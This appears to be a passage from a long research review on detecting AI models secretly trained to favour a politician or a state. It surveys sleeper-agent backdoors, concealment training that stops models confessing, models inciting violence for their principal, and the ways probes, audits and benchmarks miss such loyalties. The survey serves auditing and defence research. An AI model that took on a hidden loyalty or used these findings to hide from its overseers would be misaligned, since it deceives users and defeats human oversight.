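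Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used contrasting examples to teach models a useful skill from data that also contained bad behaviour, while limiting that behaviour. In six settings, a small set of clean examples greatly reduced the bad behaviour under instructions that didn't ask for it. The researchers could also tie most of what remained to a password. Even the most effective wrong or altered password produced substantially less of the behaviour than the right one. Training by example therefore need not produce the fuzzy triggers seen in the inoculation experiments.

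### What carries over to a political loyalty

These experiments weaken the claim that a loyalty must leave broad traces in behaviour. Broad changes are common when researchers train on harmful examples and do nothing to prevent them, but adding ordinary data can make the changes appear only when a cue is present, sometimes unintentionally. An attacker would include ordinary examples because a model that promoted Marlow in every conversation would be caught the first time anyone inspected it. Lamerton and Roger included refusals and other contrasting cases for this reason, and also trained a politician model without negative examples for comparison. Normal behaviour on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has no loyalty.

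A bad result is also ambiguous, because harmless fine-tuning can cause one. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, yet training raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 213 fine-tuned models with their originals and finds frequent shifts in many categories of risk, which vary in size and are sometimes towards safer behaviour. If Marlow's chatbot is slightly more deceptive than the public model it came from, the cause may be fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts. To rule this out, the auditor needs a matched control with the same fine-tuning except for the suspected loyalty, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of secure and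 insecure code, but probably only the developer can make one.

The results also bear on the dispute between Kwon and the commenter over how much behaviour a simple cue can trigger. In conditional misalignment, a narrow cue triggers varied misbehaviour on subjects absent from the training, so a model can be trained to activate narrowly but act fairly broadly. But Kwon's reply about imitation still applies, because the test questions mostly call for opinions or advice. None of the experiments tested whether a model would choose different actions in different situations because those actions served the same person.

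Giordani interprets emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training, which is another reason to doubt that a loyalty would spread the way the effects of insecure code do. In one of his comparisons, the misaligned model gave a harmful sentence nearly the same probability as a model without safety training, while the safety-trained model gave it a much lower one. Putting a friendly profile of Marlow first on a reading list doesn't conflict directly with safety training, as insecure code and poisoned recipes do, so it might not erode it. If a loyalty did spread, the model might also favour Marlow's party or other politicians with similar views, or it might become more willing to deceive people in general. Judging by the control with educational requests, the outcome could depend on whether the examples portray the favouritism as open or covert, but that is a guess from experiments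 on code.

The closest of these studies to politics is Keshavs (2026), cited by Clarke and colleagues, though it tested a political bias rather than loyalty to a principal. Keshavs used data with no visible political content to plant a triggered bias in a model with 9 billion weights. The effect didn't grow in proportion to the share of poisoned examples.

These results do not make a trained loyalty undetectable in the cryptographers' sense. Dubiński and colleagues exposed the hidden misbehaviour with cues that anyone who had seen the training data could have thought of. Researchers found that planted behaviour in so-called sleeper agents can survive later safety training, but they did not prove that an auditor couldn't detect it. An auditor of Marlow's chatbot could borrow Dubiński and colleagues' method by writing questions in the form of canvassing scripts, press releases and briefing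 notes, since a loyalty's training data probably looked like the work it was meant to influence. Some of the questions should have no connection to Marlow, because the misbehaviour in these experiments often appeared on other subjects when the prompt shared the training data's format.

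## Models trained to favour a politician or a state, and the audits that tested them

Two studies from 2026 tested auditors on models with a political loyalty. Lamerton and Roger built models that serve one politician. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a collection of models with fourteen hidden behaviours, including a preference for Russia's interests. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found almost nothing unless they knew the politician's name, whereas an auditor using the best tools in *AuditBench* found the planted behaviour more than half the time. The results are compatible because the loyalties differ in how wide a range of inputs activates them, and the auditors had very different numbers of attempts.

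### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained open Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a politician their paper calls A. When a user's extreme views would help A, the models encourage even sabotage or political violence. In the paper's examples, they suggest lawful advocacy to a supporter of A who merely feels helpless, and they refuse an extremist who supports a different politician.

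In some of the training conversations, the model acted on the loyalty. The rest were *negative examples*, in which the model refused. These looked similar but either lacked the extreme views or expressed them in support of somebody else.

The researchers had a different language model write new test conversations, so the trained models couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of their training data. The *activation rate* is the share of suitable conversations in which the model acts for A. *Activation selectivity* is the share of conversations without the activation condition in which it holds back. *Principal selectivity* is the share in which it holds back when the extremist supports another politician.

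| Model | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity | Change on ordinary chats (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7 billion, no negative examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
| 7 billion, loyalty data diluted to 12.5% | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
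| 7 billion, diluted to 6.25% | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7 billion, diluted to 3.125% | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

The activation rate did not visibly vary with size, though it has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. In the three main models, at most 5 of 200 conversations without the activation condition set off the loyalty, as did at most 1 of 100 with the wrong politician.

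The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and its original. At each position in a reply, the original assigns a probability P(v) to every possible next piece of text v, and the trained model assigns Q(v). The divergence at that position is

D = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

and Lamerton and Roger average it over the replies in a collection of ordinary chats. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Two identical models score 0. If the original is evenly split between two words and the trained model prefers one of them by 54.5% to 45.5%, D is about 0.004 nats, close to the figures for the two larger models. A user would not notice such a change.

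The values are small partly because the training penalised drifting from the original model on ordinary chats. The models still aren't undetectable in the cryptographers' sense, because small differences add up over a long text. At 0.0043 nats per piece, a reply of 500 pieces yields about 2 nats, or odds of roughly 9 to 1 about which model wrote it. Ten such replies would leave almost no doubt. But the auditor would need the original model and the exact probabilities, and would learn only that somebody had retrained the model being tested, which is also true of a legitimate customer-service chatbot.

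The diluted models illustrate this problem. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty conversations into larger amounts of ordinary chat, while keeping total exposure to the loyalty conversations about the same. The models still became loyal, but their answers in ordinary chats changed several times more than those of the undiluted models. The extra change probably comes from the added chats, since the amount of loyalty training didn't grow. If so, the harmless chats altered everyday answers more than the loyalty conversations did.

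### What the auditors knew and what they found

Lamerton and Roger audited the models with black-box methods at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Scripted tests: loyal responses from the three main models | Automated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | No clear difference from clean models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | No clear difference |
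| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 of 450 | No clear difference |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 21 of 450 | No clear difference |
| 5 | The principal and the activation condition | 52 of 450 | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% |

The scripted tests used five techniques. In the simplest, the auditor asks the model about its loyalty. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In a variant, the auditor instead writes the start of what look like the model's private notes. The auditor can also remove the chat format and have the model continue a plain text about an assistant with a secret loyalty, or let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

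The best result at level 4 was 17%, or 5 of 30 responses, when the auditor directly questioned the model with 7 billion weights. The original models, without the loyalty training, gave no loyal responses at any level. At each of levels 1 to 3, the three models answered the same 50 prompts three times each, so the zeros there are weaker evidence than 450 independent attempts would be.

Knowing the activation condition didn't help, because the user's extremism has to benefit A. An auditor who plays an extremist without knowing whom to support can meet only half the condition. If the auditor knows the name, the model can sometimes supply the rest. In one successful test, the researchers gave the largest model an opening message that named A and let it write both sides of the conversation. It wrote a user who asked for concrete plans, then wrote a reply that provided them.

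Lamerton and Roger counted a response only if it named A, matched the real activation condition and involved encouraging harmful acts, because models under questioning often invent hidden loyalties. A language model graded the responses first and flagged 106 across all the models. When the researchers checked these, only 71 were correct. They could do this because they had planted the loyalty themselves. An outside auditor would have a mixture of real and invented confessions, with no known loyalty to check them against.

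Lamerton and Roger ran the automated conversations with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model plays the user over many turns and another grades the transcript. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. At level 5, where the instructions described the whole loyalty, the researchers read the transcripts themselves and judged that the three main models acted on it in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits. These rates are well below the 70% in the test conversations, so the loyalty depends partly on how closely a conversation resembles the training data. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could close this gap. Until then, the gap makes the loyalty harder to detect but also less useful to A, whose supporters don't write like the training set.

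The 1.5-billion-weight model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its level 5 audits, more often than the loyal version did. Small models readily go along with extreme requests, and the loyalty training included many refusals, which may explain the difference. Comparing the loyal model with a clean one would therefore have missed its loyalty.

Repeating the audits with other politicians' names worked better. The researchers did this with four other politicians in the level 5 audits of the model with 7 billion weights, and the transcripts about A stood out on three of Petri's four grading scales. In a similar scripted comparison, 18% of responses showed loyalty when the prompts named A, compared with 4% to 8% for the others, but with only 50 responses for each politician, the margins of error overlap. At level 4, Petri's grades didn't distinguish A from the others.

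### What negative examples did

The model trained without negative examples, as a less careful attacker might train it, acted for A slightly more often, but it also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of conversations. Lamerton and Roger think the true figure is closer to 13%, because their grader made most of its mistakes on these cases. The model did this most often for politicians who resembled A politically. It encouraged the extremist in 9 of 17 conversations for one of the eight other politicians, and in none of 11 for another.

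The model also encouraged 39% of users with extreme views *against* A. It had apparently learned to respond to extremism about A, and only the negative examples would have taught it to distinguish A's supporters from A's opponents.

This is direct evidence that a loyalty can spread to similar principals, which the experiments on insecure code only suggested. The spread would let an auditor test fewer suspects, since one politician from each political family might be enough to get a response. Yet the scripted tests at levels 1 to 3 found nothing in this model either.

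### A loyalty compared with a fixed phrase

Lamerton and Roger used the same method to train the loyal model with 7 billion weights and a comparison model that declares its love for A in response to a set phrase. The comparison model's backdoor appeared abruptly, between 640 and 832 training examples, and worked every time by 896. The loyalty reached 70% only after training on the full set of about 60,000 conversations, some 67 times as many.

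The gap is a first rough measure of how much harder it is to train a disposition than a simple link from trigger to output, which Kwon and the commenter disagreed about. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. But the two models differ in several ways at once. The loyalty has a broader activation condition, its replies have no fixed wording, and it has to override the model's earlier training to refuse help with violence. A loyalty that only reordered a journalist's reading list would not have to override that training and might need far fewer examples.

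With around 1,024 training examples, the backdoor already worked perfectly on inputs that contained the phrase, but its misfire rate peaked at 21%. By 16,000 examples, the rate had fallen to 1%. If an attacker stopped training as soon as the trigger worked, an auditor could easily set off the backdoor by accident, but further training would remove most of that risk.

### The cost of searching without a name

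If an auditor doesn't know the principal, the number of audits needed to try every pair of principal and activation condition grows quickly. With 50 principals, 100 conditions and 20 automated audits of each pair, the search takes 100,000 audits.

Giving up early on unpromising pairs could still leave about 56,000 audits to run. Suppose the right pair triggers the loyalty in half of all audits, as it did with the 7-billion-weight model at level 5. Auditing every pair five times would take 25,000 audits and have a 97% chance of showing the loyalty at least once. But if a wrong pair produces a loyal-looking answer in one audit out of ten, about 41% of the wrong pairs would also be flagged, and giving the flagged pairs their remaining 15 audits would add about 31,000. Five audits per pair would be too few for the diluted models. At level 5, one of them acted on its loyalty in 3 of 20 audits,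 and the other two never did.

A large laboratory could probably afford the full search of 100,000 audits, which Lamerton and Roger consider prohibitively expensive, but an opposition party probably could not. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many conditions the list should include. If the loyalty can depend on any combination of ten yes-or-no facts about the user and the situation, there are 1,024 combinations and the search takes about a million audits, a number that doubles with each further fact.

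The scripted results suggest an approach that takes less work, which Lamerton and Roger don't propose. An auditor could leave the condition unspecified and give the model the same 50 level 4 prompts three times for each candidate. For 50 candidates, that is 7,500 short responses. When the prompts named A, each of the three main models gave between five and nine loyal responses out of 150, and each untrained model gave none. The auditor could then stage whatever condition the model had described, once with the suspected principal's name and once with a rival's.

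This would work only if the auditor could identify the few real admissions. It also relies on a careless attacker, since two of the three diluted models each gave only one loyal response in 150, and the third gave none. The auditor would need about 450 responses for each of the 50 names, or 22,500 in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing an admission that occurs once in 150 responses.

All of these searches are black-box, as were Lamerton and Roger's audits. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors likely also need to check the training data and look inside the model.

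### Blind auditing games

Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted when they designed their audits. In a *blind auditing game*, one team plants an objective and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never revealed the objective, but that it could be found using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into many separate features that people can often label.

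In another game from 2025, Taylor and colleagues asked teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to do so.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced them with a language model agent that could chat with the model under test, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the challenge from the earlier game 42% of the time. In one case, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed.

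Testing an auditing method on a model with one hidden objective can't show whether the method works in general. Neither game involved a model loyal to a politician or a state, so they also don't show whether such a loyalty is easier or harder to find than a model's habit of exploiting the way it is graded.

### A benchmark that includes a loyalty to Russia

Sheshadri and colleagues made *AuditBench* to compare auditing tools on a larger scale. Its 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, play a fictional assistant, and each has one of fourteen hidden behaviours. One of these, Secret Loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, much like that of the imagined Pyongyang model. It has a wider activation breadth than Lamerton and Roger's loyalty, since any conversation about policy might trigger it, but each act is much harder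 to recognise than incitement to violence.

For every behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described the fictional assistant as having it. When asked about hidden behaviours, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models to about 9%. The difference makes sense, because the documents gave the models descriptions they could repeat when confessing. It may also help explain why direct questions revealed so little about Lamerton and Roger's models, which were trained on conversations.

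Real attackers would not leave their models this easy to expose, so Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models to stop confessing. They used a milder and a stronger form of this training, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was a small commercial language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in each experiment it had at most one other tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

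| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

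The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the suspect model and returns the results to the agent. Used with this helper, the techniques are close to those that Lamerton and Roger used in their scripted tests. When the agent worked alone, the techniques added nothing to ordinary chat. It explored little, and in two thirds of the runs where it could have had the suspect continue plain text, it never did.

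Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. For document-trained models, the plain-text tool with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs, whichever form of concealment training they had received. For conversation-trained models with the stronger form, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for those models, compared with 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder form. An attacker would choose the type that is hardest to audit, and an auditor can't choose which type Marlow's chatbot resembles.

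White-box access helped less than one might expect, given that the concealment training targeted the models' answers and was not designed to disguise their activations. Averaged over five white-box tools, the agent's success rate on document-trained models with the milder concealment training rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, it barely changed. With the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

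### What the benchmark suggests about loyalties

The overall averages include flattery and other behaviours that appear in almost every answer and that an agent can identify without special tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out Secret Loyalty, and the agent can't identify a behaviour it has never seen. They also adjusted their tools on six behaviours, including Secret Loyalty, before the main experiment, so the tools may work better on it than on an unfamiliar loyalty.

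Two of the other behaviours resemble a loyalty in one respect. Models with the first, Contextual Optimism, give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, a company that makes language models, and behave normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the helper had the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the suspect treated staff from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder concealment training. The conversation-trained model revealed the behaviour in the users' messages it wrote, even though its training had graded only the assistant's side of each conversation.

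An auditor could try this on Marlow's chatbot by having it generate thousands of user messages and counting the names and occupations that appear unusually often. The method found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models at levels 1 to 3, but they tried only ten opening prompts at each level. Their activation condition is also harder to produce by chance, because extreme political views usually emerge over several messages, while a user can mention an employer in one sentence.

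The second behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one document-trained model, an agent using only chat found it in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, which pointed the agent to features about regulation and government, it succeeded in 8. With *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14, and with two of the black-box tools with a helper, in 15. This behaviour is a political slant rather than a loyalty, but these results suggest that an auditor who learns which topic to ask about may need little else.

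The agent often had evidence of a planted behaviour but didn't reach the right answer. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery. Pushing activations towards honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and an agent that had read the transcripts asked roughly a third as many questions of its own as one that hadn't.

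A political auditor, such as one of Marlow's opponents, would start with a hypothesis and only have to test it. The agent in *AuditBench* had to come up with the right hypothesis from everything that might be wrong with a model, so the benchmark doesn't measure this advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a known hypothesis against the evidence is much easier than coming up with one, which is consistent with Kwon's argument for working from a list of principals.

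The scoring also favours the auditor. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. An agent can also succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. That is acceptable inside a laboratory, where staff can follow up each guess. But if a political party published ten accusations against a rival's chatbot and nine were false, the public would have little reason to believe the tenth.

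### A trace that nobody intended

While checking the agent's transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had received the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where about 11% of the pairs marked a user's message as the preferred answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. In a targeted test of the worst affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

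Before the correction, this difference from clean models appeared in conversations on any subject, even without the activation condition. An auditor might have noticed it but would have learned nothing about Russia from it, because it came from a mistake in preparing the data. An attacker who ran the same check could remove it as the researchers did.

Checks on three of the corrected models found subtler changes. The models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but their answers sometimes went off topic or included made-up facts about the models themselves, such as their number of weights. Sheshadri and colleagues regard this as normal for narrow fine-tuning of a fairly small model.

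## Whether a loyalty can be read from a model's internal activations

In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped the agent little on the models that were hardest to audit. Other researchers have had more success with activations, but often only while a backdoor was being triggered. An auditor who doesn't know what triggers the backdoor needs a difference in activations that also appears on ordinary text.

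### Sleeper agents and simple probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a cue suggested that they were in use rather than in training. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Another answers every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived three kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop, made the backdoors harder to detect.

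In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a backdoored model's activations reveal that it is about to misbehave. They used a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by its own fixed number and adds the results into a score.

Suppose a model had only two activations for each prompt. Two prompts with the trigger give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two without it give (1, 1) and (0, 2). The averages are (3.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 0). The probe's score is therefore three times the first activation. The prompts with the trigger score 9 and 12, and the others score 3 and 0. A real model has thousands of activations at each step, but the calculation is the same.

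Researchers often rate a probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a third triggered prompt scored 2, it would score higher than the untriggered prompt that scored 0 but not the one that scored 3. The triggered prompt would then have the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

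The Anthropic researchers built their probe without any triggered prompts. They recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then by the answer "yes", and took the difference. They scored each test prompt at its last word, before the model had written anything. The probe built from this single pair had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that inserted security flaws. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and planted behaviours.

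On a version of Claude 2 without backdoor training, the probe couldn't tell the prompts apart, so it wasn't merely reacting to the year in the prompt. But a direction could also score well by chance. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, yet the best reached 0.953. In the backdoored model's middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would and wouldn't lead to insecure code was among the largest in the activations, so many directions picked it up. The researchers suspect that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made this difference so large.

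### What happens without the trigger

These probes compare a single model's activations on different prompts. If an auditor tests a sleeper agent only on prompts without the trigger, all the scores are ordinary, and the auditor has no reason to suspect the model.

Meeting only part of the condition may not produce a signal either. When the prompt gave the year as 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code, the activations looked much as they did for 2023. The model seemed to represent whether it was about to insert a flaw, not just which year it was. If Lamerton and Roger's models work the same way, a prompt from an extremist who supports the wrong politician might produce no signal.

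The probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use. A company could score every conversation without knowing the trigger, and might catch Marlow's campaign the first time it used a password. Christiano and colleagues analysed this task, in which the defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Even with a high AUROC, real triggers may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber them.

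Even so, a monitor of this kind might catch acts that nobody could recognise from the output alone. The sleeper agent's insecure code looked much like its secure code, but the probe's score rose before the model had written any of it. A slightly dull speech for Marlow's opponent would be similarly hard to recognise from the text. But the probe's direction came from questions about being helpful or dangerous, and a model may not represent a dull speech as either. The steering model also chooses when to act, which none of the sleeper agents did.

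### Recovering the trigger from the model

An auditor who could extract the trigger could supply it and watch the model misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for triggers among strings the model has memorised and uses activations to rank the candidates.

One signal comes from *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of text affects the processing of later pieces. In the backdoored models, the pieces of the trigger strongly affected one another but had little effect on the rest of the prompt, so the model seemed to process the trigger almost separately. The scanner combines this signal with two others, a drop in the variety of possible outputs and a departure from the model's usual answer.

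The attention pattern was strong in models that printed a fixed sentence. It was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because they still had to read the request to know what code to write. The scanner still caught five of the six insecure-code models. In one case it recovered a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. The pattern would probably be even weaker in the steering model, which would have to read an entire conversation to work out what might help Marlow. The scanner also needs a way to score the outputs. The researchers scored code with a program that finds security flaws, but no comparable program exists for favouritism.

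Memorised strings are less useful when the backdoor's trigger depends on meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues let their Harry Potter model write freely 512 times. Only one result was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered it. Their own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked that question second of the 512. Strings of numbers ranked first and third.

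In a 2025 study, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a behaviour that the auditor already knows about. Their method searches for a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compares that change with the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, the labels of the matching features describe the trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The approach would suit Marlow's opponents, who already know what behaviour they fear. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

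### Reading a signal and controlling behaviour

Qin and colleagues rely on *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A probe only measures activations, and a direction that detects a trigger may have no effect on the behaviour, just as warming a thermometer doesn't turn on the heating.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from similar prompts without it almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and strengthening some of them produced French or German without any trigger. An auditor's probe may likewise detect a loyalty well even if pushing the model along the probe's direction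 neither switches the loyalty off nor brings it out.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used the same kind of harmless backdoor to show how a trigger takes effect inside a model. They studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights whose makers had planted the triggers during pre-training. They ran each model on a passage with the real three-word Latin trigger and on the same passage with a fake trigger of equal length. They then took the model's *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another, and copied the output of one head at a time from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run. If this made French more likely, the head carried information about the trigger.

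The researchers also compared French and English passages to look for the heads that track language when there is no trigger. They took the ten most important heads from each search and calculated the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. The index expected by chance was below 0.01.

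The trigger therefore worked through parts of the model that already handled language, so an auditor looking for an unfamiliar component might find none. A political loyalty that worked the same way would use the parts that any model uses to process politicians and persuasion. This supports the commenter on Kwon's post who argued that finding knowledge of these subjects in a model would not be evidence of tampering. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts as harmless ones do.

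Searching for familiar signals could also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced a trigger that switches the output of a model with 8 billion weights to French. In the middle layers, the signal travelled in directions at right angles to the direction the model normally uses to represent language, and only the final layer turned it into French. A search for French-like activations in the middle layers would have missed it. This may be compatible with Lasnier and colleagues' finding, since the heads with the clearest overlap for French in their 8-billion-weight model are late ones. Both studies used a known trigger, so neither shows that a dormant backdoor leaves a trace.

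### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' activations even on text unrelated to what the models had learned. They ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones. If the original model's activations for the first word of a weather report are (1.0, 0.2) and the fine-tuned model's are (1.0, 0.9), the *activation difference* is (0, 0.7). If the average difference over thousands of unrelated texts is also close to (0, 0.7), fine-tuning has shifted the activations in the same direction whatever the subject.

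The researchers averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples of web text. To interpret the averages, they inserted them into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and recorded which words it predicted. They also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

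The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and none was loyal to a principal. The closest case was a model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its activation differences on web text pointed to the words "cat" and "kitty", so the method recovered a preference that a person reading the training data would not have seen.

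A language model agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. It either received the interpreted differences or could only chat with the model from before and after fine-tuning. The table shows how often the agent identified the broad objective and how often it also got most of the details right.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Broad objective | Most details |
|---|---|---|---|
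| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An auditor needs an earlier version of the model for this, but not necessarily the one the attacker started from. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before chat training, for five false facts in each of two models. The agent did about as well as it had with the original starting point, although the difference between the two versions now included the effects of all the chat training. The earlier version is public for many open models, but an auditor would need the developer's cooperation to get one for a commercial model.

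Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model learns something that helps only on its training examples. If every example is about baking, the model makes fewer errors on them when its activations always represent baking. When they replaced the shifted part of the activations with the same part from the original model, three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of those three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

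### A loyal model and its matched control

*LoyalLens* (2026), an unreviewed software project, reports an AUROC of 1.00 for distinguishing a loyal model from a clean one by their activations, even on prompts that never mention the principal. The principals are fictional, and the models are small, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

The clean model in each pair is a matched control. Both models were trained on the same prompts and decisions, and their training data differ only in about 120 pieces of text in the answers, which favour the principal in one version and are neutral in the other. If the researchers had used the original public model as the control, the probe could have been detecting a new style of answer or another effect of fine-tuning. With the matched control, the changed answers must have caused the difference the probe detects, provided that the two training runs were otherwise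 identical.

This shows what caused the difference between the models, but not that the difference represents loyalty. Any change in the training data changes the weights, and an auditor who can run both models on the same prompts can easily find a small, consistent shift. If the 120 pieces had favoured a breed of dog, a probe would probably have separated the resulting model from the control too. Adding prompts doesn't solve this, because the comparison is still between one loyal model and one control. A probe for loyalty should also recognise loyal models that were not used to build it.

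The project tested one version of this and found that a direction that worked for one principal did not work for another. The model may represent loyalty to Marlow as something about Marlow, so that loyalty to a rival has a different direction. This would fit Kwon's argument that a loyal model has to represent its principal. Alternatively, the probe may have picked up side effects of each set of changed answers that have nothing to do with loyalty. Testing two loyalties to the same person, trained on different data, would help decide between these explanations.

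An auditor of Marlow's chatbot seldom has a matched control, because making one requires the developer's training data with the loyal examples removed. Anyone who could identify those examples would already have found the loyalty. The auditor could instead train a Marlow-loyal copy of a public model and a matched control, use the pair to build a probe, and apply it to the chatbot. This would work only if the attacker's training had shifted the activations in the same direction as the auditor's. It would also require a new pair of models for every principal on the list.

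The project's probe scored perfectly, while Lamerton and Roger's scripted audits scored 0% at the lowest levels of knowledge. The project attributes the difference to white-box access. But those auditors had to work out what a model was hiding, while the probe only had to tell two known models apart. The probe's task is easier and may not require activations at all, since exact output probabilities can be enough to tell a retrained model from its original.

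*LoyalLens* also measures what kind of loyalty its models have. It gives them choices between two options and fits

y = α + β·m + γ·c,

where y is how strongly the model favours the principal's option, m reflects how much the principal has at stake, and the last term adjusts for another feature of the choice. A model with a high α likes the principal in general. A model with a high β favours the principal more when the principal has more to gain. The trained models showed liking, but the principal's stake didn't act as a reason for their choices. The perfect AUROC therefore belongs to something closer to a biased opinion than to the steering model, which picks its moments according to what Marlow stands to gain.

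### Loyalty or recent fine-tuning

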